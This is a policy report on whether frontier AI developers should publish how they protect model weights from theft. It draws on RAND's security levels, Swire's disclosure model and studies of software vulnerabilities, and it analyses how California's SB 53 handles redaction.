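# Publishing how AI model weights are protected: the risk of informing attackers, and redaction and confidential reporting in frontier AI laws

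## Model weights, security disclosures and the argument that they guide attackers

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, performs a long series of arithmetic steps. Its designers fix the order of the steps, called the model's architecture, and training sets the numbers used in them, typically many billions. Anyone who has the file containing these numbers, knows the architecture and can rent enough computer chips can run the model without the company that made it.

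Many frontier developers, the companies that train models with the most computing power, keep the weights of their best systems secret. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now call for them to explain, in one form or another, how they do this. The explanation usually appears in a frontier AI framework, a developer's written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. These explanations interest both people who want to know whether the protections work and people who want to get past them, so each law has to set how much each group can see.

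### Why a theft cannot be undone

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would target a model's weights first. A rival who wants to build a model of the same quality needs the training data, the algorithmic know-how and a great deal of computing power. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and chips to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The gap between these costs matters more than the exact 2024 figures.

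A stolen copy also escapes the developer's controls. A company that serves its model over the internet can log what people ask, block dangerous requests and suspend accounts, but it can do none of this for a copy in someone else's data centre. Some safeguards remain in the stolen weights, because the model was trained to refuse certain questions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove these safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale.

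Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft for some time. Stolen weights also cannot be revoked the way a stolen password can be changed. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. The harm from a leak can fade as comparable models become available elsewhere, which RAND lists among the things to weigh when deciding how much protection a model deserves.

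### Attackers and security levels

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, to sort hostile operations into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs to thwart it.

| Category | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Matching level |
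|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
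| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders share a row with criminal groups because defending against either costs about the same, although a disgruntled researcher has far less money and far more access. When RAND published, it judged that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, which is the level of protection in the bottom row (SL5).

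Each level combines a goal (whom the system should stop) with a benchmark (a list of concrete measures that would probably achieve it). Developers have adopted the goals more readily than the benchmarks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that promises security "generally aligned" with SL2 for models that could give a certain degree of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A footnote in that framework explains that the alignment is with RAND's goals and principles, and leaves out the concrete measures. The evaluators rightly called the wording vague, since a company could meet it with almost any defences it thought adequate.

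RAND did not offer its security levels as a standard, but a non-profit task force is now writing one. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published a first draft that keeps RAND's description of the OC5 attacker almost word for word and sets out controls that supplement the US government's general catalogue of security measures. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They worry most about a company close to automating AI research, because a rival state would have strong reasons to steal its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar scheme to the know-how behind training, and leaves each organisation to decide which insights are worth protecting.

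### The roadmap argument

The roadmap argument is that publishing how a company protects something, such as model weights, shows attackers how to get past the protection. RAND describes a common sequence in which an attacker identifies software the target uses, then acquires a vulnerability in it. Identifying the software takes time and risks discovery, because the attacker has to probe the target's systems or get close to its staff. Reading a published description of those systems is quick and doesn't alert the target.

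RAND concluded that in most cases vulnerability to a single attack route can compromise an organisation's security, and that heavy spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. An attacker may not need a description of the gap, because a detailed and honest account of everything a company protects reveals by omission what it has neglected. A patient reader can also combine that account with job advertisements, conference talks and suppliers' press releases that each reveal little on their own.

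Some defences also work only if attackers don't know about them. One example is a honeypot, a fake copy of the weights that the security team leaves on a poorly secured server to see whether anyone opens it. RAND includes honeypots at SL3, though it notes that many experts think them ineffective, and recommends that most employees not know which ones are in use. At SL4, it recommends that developers treat details of the weight security system as sensitive, store the relevant documents securely and discuss the system only in secure places. RAND also accepts that developers hold security information they cannot responsibly share with outsiders. Its view has some credibility here because it had no product to protect and wrote the report to help outsiders engage with developers on security.

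The argument also depends on the fact that a developer cannot undo a publication or a theft. Companies can patch many software flaws within days, but measures such as secure buildings and new chip features take years to put in place, which is why Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on them. A developer that disclosed a gap in these measures would reveal it long before it could close it. If the model is dangerous enough, even a small rise in the chance of theft could outweigh a large gain in public understanding.

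The standard reply is that a defence which fails once people know about it was a poor defence. Security specialists call this reliance on attackers' ignorance "security through obscurity". RAND's benchmarks support the reply up to a point. A developer at SL3 has to assume that attackers may have spent more time researching the system than the people who built it, and has to maintain two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. One of RAND's example controls, a server that holds the weights and sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, would still work if its details were published. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model through that channel would take about 285 years, or about 28 if a tenth of the file were enough. RAND advises planning for a reduction at least that large.

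The argument that disclosure guides attackers is therefore strong for decoys and weak for bandwidth limits, and most defences fall somewhere between. Software security has the longest record of evidence on how often attackers benefit from published details.

### What secrecy costs

In *Security*, an undated talk on data-centre and model-weight security, Lisa Thiergart, the first-named author of the SL5 draft, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. She added that nobody had stated this publicly. Her estimate is an informed guess based on working with these companies' security staff, and citizens and legislators without such contacts have no basis for making one.

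That would matter less if a theft harmed only the developer. RAND points out that a company's private view of the threats it faces is reasonable while only its own finances are at stake, but becomes a problem once its mistakes would harm other people. Secrecy makes this worse, because a company gains little reputation from paying for good security if outsiders cannot tell it from bad. A company with something to hide can also make the roadmap argument as easily as one with excellent defences, and the two look the same from outside.

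*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, found that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency. It listed safety and security practices among the areas where information is lacking, and argued for a "trust but verify" approach.

Published commitments also help people hold a company accountable. An employee can compare a rule such as "two people must approve every access" with what happens at work, and after an incident an investigator can check it against the access logs. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a commitment to be "generally aligned with SL2", because nobody outside the company can say what would count as a violation.

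Other developers can also learn from what is published. RAND found that even some senior security experts were unfamiliar with certain offensive tools, especially those that states use, or assumed they were infeasible. The SL5 draft is an attempt to pool such knowledge, and its named contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. Alongside their recommendations, Thiergart and colleagues list unsolved problems, such as whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help and whether encrypted long-distance links between sites can withstand attack by a state. They also note that memory protection in a commercial chip, NVIDIA's Blackwell, depends on the main processor of the host machine. This discloses a weakness, but the chip is widely sold, and a thief would still have to find out which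 developers rely on it and how.

The same is true on a larger scale of RAND's report, which lists 38 attack routes in nine categories, from tricking staff out of their passwords to armed break-ins and military takeover, and gives hundreds of real examples. For each route, it estimates each kind of attacker's chances against a company with only basic security. Bribery, for instance, has up to a 20 per cent chance of helping an amateur towards the weights, 60 to 80 per cent for a criminal group and more than 80 per cent for a top-priority state operation. The report then sets out defences, level by level. Thieves can read all this as easily as security teams can, but a developer can still keep secret which of these defences it has, how they work and where they fail.

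### Four levels of detail

"Security information" can be more or less precise, though both sides of this dispute tend to treat it as one category. Describing a single defence at a hypothetical company in increasing detail helps show the difference.

| Level of detail | What the invented developer might write |
|---|---|
| Aim | We defend our weights against criminal groups. |
| Control | Two people must approve every access to the weights. |
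| Implementation | Requests go through an internal web tool that uses a named supplier's login service. Any two of eight listed engineers can approve them, and approval lasts eight hours. |
| Weakness | During an outage the engineer on call can switch off the second approval, and nobody reviews those cases until the following Monday. |

An amateur who reads the company's stated aim learns that the company thinks it can stop much better equipped people, which the amateur could have guessed. A criminal group learns that the company is planning for groups like it. A state service learns that the company does not claim it can stop a state, which is slightly more interesting but would surprise no intelligence agency after RAND's public verdict on internet-connected models. The main risk is that if every developer published its aim, a thief could compare them and see whose was lowest.

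Disclosing the control itself, two-person approval, gives away a little more. An amateur can do nothing with it. A criminal group that had planned to bribe one employee now knows that it needs two, or one and a stolen login, which is useful to the group but also discouraging. RAND wants employees to know that the company monitors their dealings with the weights, also to deter them. Its public SL3 list already includes approval by at least two people for changes to sensitive code, so a professional would expect a similar rule. A state service with an agent on the staff would learn of the rule from the agent. Saying that a company uses honeypots, or decoys, also reveals little, since they are on the same list, but their locations have to stay secret.

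Publishing the implementation helps the criminal group most. Without touching the company's network, it learns of eight people it can deceive, bribe or threaten and a supplier it can attack. RAND gives such a group a 60 to 80 per cent chance of making progress through the services and equipment that a company with basic security uses. The amateur may also gain if the named login service has a known flaw that the company has not patched, because ready-made toolkits let people with very little skill test for such flaws. A state service could probably have got the same facts by other means. RAND puts its chance of placing its own candidate inside a company at 40 to 60 per cent for a standard operation and above 80 per cent for a top-priority one. Publication would still save it months and spare it the risk of losing an agent.

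Disclosing the weakness helps every kind of attacker. The criminal group and the state service now need one engineer instead of two, and they know to wait for an outage. An amateur who tricks the right engineer out of a password could have a chance too. Professionals would have looked for a bypass anyway (RAND warns that multi-person approval is worthless if a "force submit" feature can skip it), but searching takes longer than being told. How long the damage lasts depends on the repair. The invented company could close this gap in an afternoon, after which the sentence would be harmless and perhaps useful to its competitors, but a gap that required a new building would take much longer to close.

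Unfortunately, more detailed disclosures are both more valuable and more dangerous. The aim and the control show the public what a company has promised. But whether the promise is any good depends on how the approval tool works and what happens during an outage, and those details would also help a thief.

### Who reads it, and in what form

Publication is only one way to let outsiders check how a company protects its model weights. A regulator can read material withheld from the public and punish a company that falls short. RAND researchers who studied compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors found that such a regime needs capable institutions, security requirements, verification of compliance and a means of enforcement. A regulator can verify little if it sees only a company's security aims.

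Serious security testing already works like an audit, in which an outside body examines confidential material and reports a conclusion. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for an elite external team that receives the system's design, code and employee credentials, and then tries to break in.

Other developers want the engineering lessons, but they are also competitors, and some may be careless with a rival's secrets. The SL5 task force handles this with a closed technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers and government specialists, and publishes the general result. The public is the widest audience and includes customers, journalists, independent researchers, the company's own staff and every attacker in the table above.

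Each additional holder of the complete document gives attackers another place to steal it from. RAND's list of attack routes includes less secure copies of sensitive data and outside vendors with access to information. RAND also includes several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

Lawmakers have three main tools for giving some audiences more detail than others. One is redaction, which means removing passages from a document before publication. The invented developer's third statement might then read: "Requests go through [removed]. Any two of [removed] can approve them." If the law requires the company to mark its cuts, readers can see that something is missing and roughly how much. The unredacted copy still exists, so someone with access to both versions can judge whether each cut was justified. It matters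 a great deal who chooses the cuts, since a company may be tempted to remove embarrassing passages as well as dangerous ones.

A public summary is a new, less detailed text, such as "we restrict access to our weights and require joint approval". It is easier to read than a redacted page, but it hides more, because readers cannot see where the author left something out. A company could publish that sentence whether or not its engineers can switch off the second approval.

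Confidential filing means giving the complete information to a public authority that must keep it from the public. It usually needs an exemption from public-records law, because many governments must otherwise release the files they hold when a member of the public requests them. Citizens learn nothing directly from the filing, so they depend on officials with the time and expertise to read it, and on the authority's security. A law can also combine the tools by requiring a developer to file the complete text with a regulator, publish a redacted version and let an auditor compare the two.

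## Software vulnerabilities: when publication helps attackers and when it helps defenders

The principle most often quoted against secrecy comes from military cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a good military cipher, one of which was that an army should be able to lose the system to the enemy without coming to harm. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later turned this into a working assumption, "the enemy knows the system being used". Specialists now state Kerckhoffs's principle more broadly: a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key.

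A designer who follows the principle assumes that the design will leak, but need not publish it. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede that the intuition behind secrecy is technically correct, since attackers have more to find out if a company builds the best defences it can and also hides how they work. They object to relying on secrecy because it can create a false sense of security and because, in the field's experience, systems closed to outside examination tend to end up weaker. They add that openness as a principle does not require disclosing every detail.

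A cipher has one secret, the key, which is short, separate from the design and easy to replace, so its designer can publish everything else. A company's defences are harder to divide into parts that must stay secret and parts that can be published. In the invented company where any two of eight engineers can approve access to the weights, the list of engineers works a little like a key because the company can change it, although vetting eight new people takes a while. The position of the server room does not, because the company cannot easily move it.

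Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. It supports the standard reply to the argument that publication gives attackers a roadmap, which is that a defence that fails once people know about it was a poor one. That reply applies to a developer's list of controls but not to a list of unrepaired faults, because no designer would promise that a cipher could survive the enemy learning of a mistake in it.

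### Swire's model

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004), a law professor and former chief adviser on privacy to the Clinton administration, tried to work out when secrecy protects something. He started from two slogans that cannot both be right in general. Programmers say "there is no security through obscurity", and Americans in the Second World War said "loose lips sink ships". For any disclosure, Swire considers how much it helps attackers, by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them what to fix or alerting more of them to the problem. The table gives his names for the four combinations, with an example of each.

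| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: facts that anyone can look up | Open source: program code that outsiders will review and repair |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military: the position of traps on a base | Information sharing: a warning about a flaw that many companies have |

How much a disclosure helps attackers depends on how much protection the secret gave, which depends on whether attackers can try again and share what they learn. Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), an early draft of this argument, gives the example of a householder who digs a pit in the garden path, puts a sharpened stake at the bottom and covers it with leaves. The pit works well against a trespasser who has never walked there. One who jumps clear will step round it on the way out, so the pit loses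 most of its value against anyone who can try twice. If the trespasser posts the pit's location on the internet, it stops working even against people who have never been near the house. The householder can recover some of the value by filling in old pits and digging new ones at unpredictable times, so that every visit is like a first visit.

Secrecy is therefore most useful when the hidden defense is effective, attempts are few, each attempt teaches the attacker little, attackers don't talk to each other and the defender keeps changing the defense. It works better for hidden cameras than for pits, because an intruder can walk past a camera many times without learning that it exists. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called the model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks each factor as high or low without assigning numbers. A defender can use it to see whether a factor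 makes secrecy more or less useful, but not by how much.

Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption are poorly suited to secrecy by almost every criterion. An attacker can buy a copy of a program, attack it thousands of times at home and share the results. Keeping the design secret therefore soon stops protecting the program, which is why the programmers' slogan fits software so well.

Swire also argued that disclosure helps defenders most when many third parties use the product, the defenders among them cannot be told without also telling attackers, and nobody has the authority to order a repair. It helps defenders least on a military base, where the commander knows who they are and can tell them what to do.

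### Weight theft in Swire's terms

On this last test, a frontier developer resembles the base. It employs the people who can repair its defences, so it can contact them privately and order the work. Commercial components are the exception, because a flaw in a login service or a chip affects every customer who bought the product, and a public warning helps all of them.

How easily attackers can learn about a defence depends on its layer. Anyone can repeatedly try a developer's login pages or send its staff deceptive emails with little effort, so the details of these outer defences probably don't stay secret for long. Reaching the server that holds the weights takes an insider or a successful break-in, and a clumsy attempt may expose the insider or get the intruder shut out. A state intelligence service that has learned how that server works also has no reason to tell anyone. Secrecy about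 the inner defences should therefore last longer and, by Swire's reasoning, help defenders more.

Weight theft also weakens one of the main arguments for openness. Swire's 2001 draft points out that attacks teach defenders too, and that a defence becomes more sophisticated when people keep testing it, a point that supporters of open-source software emphasise. But this argument holds only if the defender can survive a failure. A software company can repair a product after an attack and ship a better version, whereas a developer whose weights someone has copied can apply the lesson only to its next model. Because the first break-in to reach the weights is the one that matters, a defensive trick that works just once is valuable to that developer.

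However, the developer may not know how many attempts there have been. Aitel (2004), who worked at the security firm Immunity, objected to Swire's comparison of computers with physical security and asked, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" People notice when someone steals their chair, but they may not notice the theft of a security plan or model weights. A developer could rely on secrecy about its inner defences for years after losing it, so it makes sense to design for Kerckhoffs's assumption even where Swire's model favours keeping quiet.

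### What happened when software flaws became public

Swire's model leaves open how much attackers gain from publication in practice. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, tried to measure this with 14 honeypots. These decoy computers had no legitimate users, so the researchers could treat their traffic as hostile. The researchers recorded it in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They picked 328 software flaws at random from a public database and used known attack signatures to count the attempts to exploit each one. At any moment a flaw was secret (neither published nor patched), published without a patch, or patched.

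One study's simplest estimate compares the change in attacks on published flaws with the change in attacks on flaws that were still secret. On average, publication added 0.74 attacks per machine per day, and a patch for an already published flaw removed 0.48.

The period-by-period table behind these averages seems to contain a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the table lists this change as a rise of 1.96, and the averages include that figure. If the change is entered as a fall, the estimated effect of publication drops to about 0.25 attacks a day, less than the standard error of 0.33 that Arora and colleagues reported for their original estimate. The estimated effect of patching a known flaw drops to roughly zero.

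A regression that compares each flaw with itself over time, which the slip should not affect, gives 0.11 extra attacks a day after publication and another 0.17 once a patch comes out. After allowing for the age of each flaw and patch, the researchers found that attacks jump when a flaw becomes public and then tail off. Their estimate from that last analysis that patches prevent about 31 attacks per machine per day is hard to reconcile with the raw averages of 0.55 for secret flaws, 0.45 for published ones and 0.07 for patched ones.

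All three methods point to some rise in attacks after publication, though its size is unknown. The raw averages also show that attackers were exploiting some flaws before publication, so secrecy had not prevented all attacks. Attackers, as well as users, seem to have learned from patches. On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication when there was no patch and 16 days after when there was one. Arora and colleagues suggest that a patch helps attackers build their tools, and that attackers expect many users to be slow to install it.

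The limits of the data matter a lot for model weights, because a developer with good basic security worries mostly about the kinds of attack that the study could not observe. The study recorded attempted attacks on only 44 of the 328 flaws and did not measure damage. The researchers drew their sample from a database of disclosed flaws, so even the "secret" flaws later became public, and the study has no data on flaws that stayed hidden. They also warned that honeypots give no insight into targeted attacks or employees who turn on their employer, and probably over-represent trivial attacks.

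Later evidence also supports holding back detail. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares flaws made public through full disclosure with flaws made public through more limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the target population. Because both groups of flaws became public, the study does not show that silence would have been better.

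Publication can also help defenders by putting pressure on vendors. Arora and Telang, with two co-authors, studied this in 2005 using records from the SecurityFocus database and from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. As Arora and colleagues summarise the result, early disclosure led vendors to release patches earlier, and vendors were faster still when CERT/CC made the disclosure. Telang and another co-author found that vendors lose market value when someone announces a flaw in their products, which would explain why they release patches sooner. However, Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2004 that finding flaws does little to improve the quality of software, so the benefits of disclosing them don't justify the costs.

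### Coordinated disclosure

In the 1990s, people who found a software flaw often posted it straight to a mailing list such as Bugtraq, sometimes with working attack code. Supporters of this "full disclosure" said that it pushed vendors to act, and opponents said that it left users defenceless. Software security settled on a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, gives it time to prepare a repair, and then publishes. Hall and colleagues describe both steps as best practice, the private report because it allows a repair before the flaw is widely known, and the later publication because it informs everyone affected. People still argue about how long the delay should be.

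Much of the benefit comes from the deadline, because a vendor that expects a flaw to become public on a given date has a reason to hurry that a private report alone does not provide. A 2004 formal analysis by Arora, Telang and Hao Xu similarly found that neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication was best for society, and that a planner could shorten the window to make vendors deliver patches on time.

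An auditor or employee who finds a gap in a developer's defences could follow the same order if the repair is quick, as it is for the override that lets one engineer skip the second approval. If the gap takes years to close, publishing it after a few months would expose the weights, but without a deadline the developer would not be under pressure to fix it. A regulator who knows about the gap and can impose penalties might keep up that pressure.

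### An inequality, with invented numbers

The trade-off comes down to two quantities. Let A be the rise in the yearly chance of theft from what attackers learn, and let F be the fall in that chance from repairs that the developer makes because outsiders are watching. If theft is the only concern, publication pays when

F > A.

F is the chance that scrutiny forces a repair, multiplied by how much the repair lowers the risk. A is the chance that a capable attacker uses the published text, multiplied by how much that use raises the risk. The numbers in the next table are invented. Both columns start from a 4 per cent chance of theft in a year, and the changes are in percentage points.

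| | Publishing the rule that two people approve every access | Publishing the fact that the server room has a weak wall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that scrutiny forces a repair this year | 30% | 10% |
| Fall in risk after the repair | 1 point | 1 point |
| **F** | **0.30 points** | **0.10 points** |
| Chance that a capable attacker uses the text | 50% | 50% |
| Rise in risk if one does | 0.1 points | 2 points |
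| **A** | **0.05 points** | **1.00 point** |
| Chance of theft after publication | 3.75% | 4.9% |

Publishing the rule is worthwhile because staff who read it can complain when managers break it, and an attacker gains little from knowing it. Disclosing the weak wall does more harm than good because the repair is slow and the information is very useful to a thief. The second column also overstates the case for publication, because it assumes the repair takes effect on the first day, when attackers would actually have a head start.

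The comparison changes if a confidential auditor can also check the developer's controls. Suppose the auditor would have a 25 per cent chance of forcing the repair in the first column. Publication then raises the chance of a repair by only five percentage points, which lowers risk by 0.05 points and exactly cancels A. So the case for publishing even a harmless-looking control depends heavily on how good the private checks are. Public scrutiny adds a lot to security when the auditor is weak but may add almost nothing when the auditor is strong, though people might still want the information for other reasons.

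None of the software studies can supply these numbers for model weights, because an extra 0.11 or 0.74 attack attempts a day on a decoy machine can't be converted into the probability that a state intelligence service steals a particular file.

### From flaws in products to a company's defences

A researcher who suspects a flaw in a program can install a copy and test it without harming anyone. Outsiders can't copy a developer's server room, and testing the real one without permission is a crime. They can therefore spot an odd omission in a security description but can rarely find the actual fault. This makes F smaller than it is in software, unless the developer invites testers in.

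Publishing a flaw in a popular program informs attackers, but it also warns the program's millions of users. When the flaw is a gap in one AI developer's defences, only that developer needs the warning, and it may already know. Others benefit from the general lessons, which the developer can usually share without revealing where its own gap is.

Hall and colleagues are more optimistic about how much carries over to AI. They recommend the security field's practice of inviting outsiders to look for weaknesses, and they argue that technologies people cannot opt out of need ways to earn public trust, even if few users ask for this. But their subject is openness in AI systems generally, and they say the security of those systems is not their focus. They also repeat the security expert Bruce Schneier's caution that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix it promptly. This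 caution matters more for a framework that few outsiders have the expertise to read closely.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) examines a related question: whether language models are more secure when their developers publish the weights, training data and training code. It finds two flaws in the analogy with open-source software that leads many people to expect this. Users cannot confirm that the published weights came from the published data, because training does not give the same result twice and few could afford to repeat it. Developers also have no cheap and reliable way to patch a model, so attackers can use the openness at once, while a robust repair probably requires retraining.

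Nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download, so these findings do not transfer directly to closed models. They do show that openness worked for software because readers could check the published text against the running program and owners could repair it quickly. With care, a user can rebuild a program from its source code and compare the two, but outside readers have no way to check whether a company's employees follow a published rule such as two-person approval. Companies can repair procedures and software settings quickly, but not buildings and chips.

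Zingg and colleagues acknowledge an argument that openness might still make developers more honest, since even a slightly higher risk of detection could deter a dishonest one, but they worry that openness can also create unwarranted confidence. When a developer publishes a description of its security, its own staff are the people most likely to detect a false statement. They already know the implementation, so they need to read only the aim and the control. The pressure that made software vendors patch faster could therefore work on a developer too, provided that employees can report a false statement safely and somebody acts on the report.

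Competition gives developers another reason for secrecy. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a later work in the same line as Swire's model, distinguishes hiding information to keep out attackers from hiding it to beat rivals. Details of how a developer stores and serves its weights could be worth money to a competitor even if they are useless to a thief. Swire's 2001 draft predicted that companies with market power would hide more than is good for society. A law that lets developers withhold text therefore has to specify which of these reasons justifies withholding it and who checks that the reason applies.

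## California: published frameworks with redactions chosen by the developer

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI, in September 2024. That month he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to prepare a report on how the state should govern the technology. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill, but the legislature cited its principles later that year when it passed SB 53, a transparency bill that Newsom signed into law.

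Bommasani and colleagues, who drafted the report, named five areas in which developers should tell the public more, including the security of unreleased model weights. They called weights high-value assets because so many applications depend on them. They also listed protective practices that leading developers might or might not be using, since outsiders could not tell: detecting insider threats, controlling access, and confidential computing, which shields data even while a chip is processing it. Whether a company controls access to its weights is a very basic fact about its security, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from a yes.

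Bommasani and colleagues preferred publication to private reporting because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice a technology's harms, and because governments have limited resources. This reasoning fits a chatbot that gives dangerous advice better than it fits weight security, because a journalist can test a chatbot but can't inspect a server room. Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledged that a narrower audience, such as a government agency or a certified auditor, may sometimes be appropriate, and that disclosure often needs some means of verification to produce accountability.

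They made two replies to the objection that openness reveals vulnerabilities. First, they argued that the AI industry is not yet at the "Pareto frontier", the point at which getting more of one good thing means giving up some of another. While developers' practices are still immature, they could become more open without becoming less secure. Second, they distinguished general details about a model's risks, which developers can publish safely, from details of specific vulnerabilities, which people should disclose only after warning those who can fix them. They added that experience in computer security strongly suggests that security through obscurity will not work for AI.

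The distinction is sound, but they seem to have drawn it with flaws in models in mind. A flaw in one model can affect every product built on it and sometimes other developers' models too, whereas usually only the company itself can fix a gap in its defences. Their reply therefore supports publishing the aims and controls that protect weights, but gives less guidance on publishing how those controls are implemented and where they are weak. They suggested sharing commercially sensitive facts with the government, which they thought carried little risk if the government could keep them secure. SB 53 follows their advice on publication much more closely than their advice on telling the government.

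### What a developer has to publish

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

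Under section 22757.12(a), a large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten matters. One of these, in paragraph (7), is using "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers by anyone inside or outside the company.

The legislature defined "model weight" but not "unreleased". The natural reading covers the weights of any model that the developer has not made available for download, including a model that millions of people use through a website, because those weights stay on the developer's servers. A narrower reading would cover only models that the public can't use yet, leaving out many of the weights that a thief would want. Bommasani and colleagues used the same phrase and justified it by the number of applications that depend on the weights. That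 reason makes sense only for models already in use, so it supports the broader reading.

The Act requires a framework to describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" a matter, but it does not specify how much detail to give. The word "practices" suggests that the developer should name at least some controls, and that a bare aim, such as defending weights against criminal groups, would not be enough. But the Act does not list controls that a framework must mention or set a standard of protection that a developer must reach. A promise of security "generally aligned" with one of RAND's levels might well satisfy paragraph (7), although evaluators have already criticised such wording as vague. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the Act, lists the right level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

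The Act makes the published text binding. If a framework requires two people to approve every access to the weights, the developer breaks the law when its staff ignore that rule. The developer must also review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, such as dropping two-person approval, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The weakness is that the developer chooses what to promise, so it can legally make modest promises that are easy to keep.

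A large developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the results of the developer's risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework for that model. Those steps could include moving the weights to better protected servers, though the Act doesn't specify this.

### The redaction clause

Section 22757.12(f)(1) allows a developer to make redactions to these published documents that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law.

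Almost any detail about how model weights are protected could fall under the cybersecurity ground. The trade-secret ground protects a company from competitors rather than thieves. Readers need to know which ground the developer is relying on to judge a redaction, so (f)(2) requires the developer to describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, to the extent that the concerns behind the redaction permit. A developer can therefore shorten the explanation if it considers the explanation itself sensitive.

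A court could hold a developer to the strict standard that redactions be "necessary", but before any lawsuit the developer alone decides what meets it. It does not need permission to redact, and the Act gives readers no procedure for challenging a redaction. ZwillGen, a law firm, sensibly warns companies against redacting so much that their disclosures lose their value, but it expects the companies' own legal teams to work out which portions they can safely withhold.

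The developer must keep the removed text for five years. The Act does not specify when the five years begin or what happens if the model is still in use when they end.

### False statements and penalties

Section 22757.12(e) also forbids any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer must also not mislead anyone about whether it implements and complies with its own framework. Neither rule applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

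Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large frontier developer that fails to publish a compliant document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The maximum for one violation is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company in this category, and a much smaller share for the largest ones. The penalty's deterrent effect depends on how a court would count violations. If staff opened the weights a hundred times without the second approval, a court could count one violation or a hundred.

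### An invented paragraph, redacted

To see the combined effect of these clauses, suppose the invented company with the two-person rule drafts four sentences about its weights, and its lawyers then mark them up for publication.

| Draft | Published version | Ground given |
|---|---|---|
| We defend our unreleased weights against criminal groups. | Unchanged | None needed |
| Two people must approve every access, except during an outage, when the engineer on call can act alone. | Two people must approve every access, except [removed]. | Cybersecurity |
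| Requests go through a named supplier's login service to a list of eight engineers. | Requests go through [removed]. | Cybersecurity |
| We cancelled this year's outside test of these controls to save money. | [removed] | Cybersecurity |

The lawyers add a note below the text: "We removed three passages about the configuration of our systems, because publishing them could help an attacker."

A reader still learns which attackers the company plans to stop, that it has a two-person rule with an exception, and that it handles requests in some systematic way. A thief also learns that the exception exists, but would have to spend time finding out when it applies.

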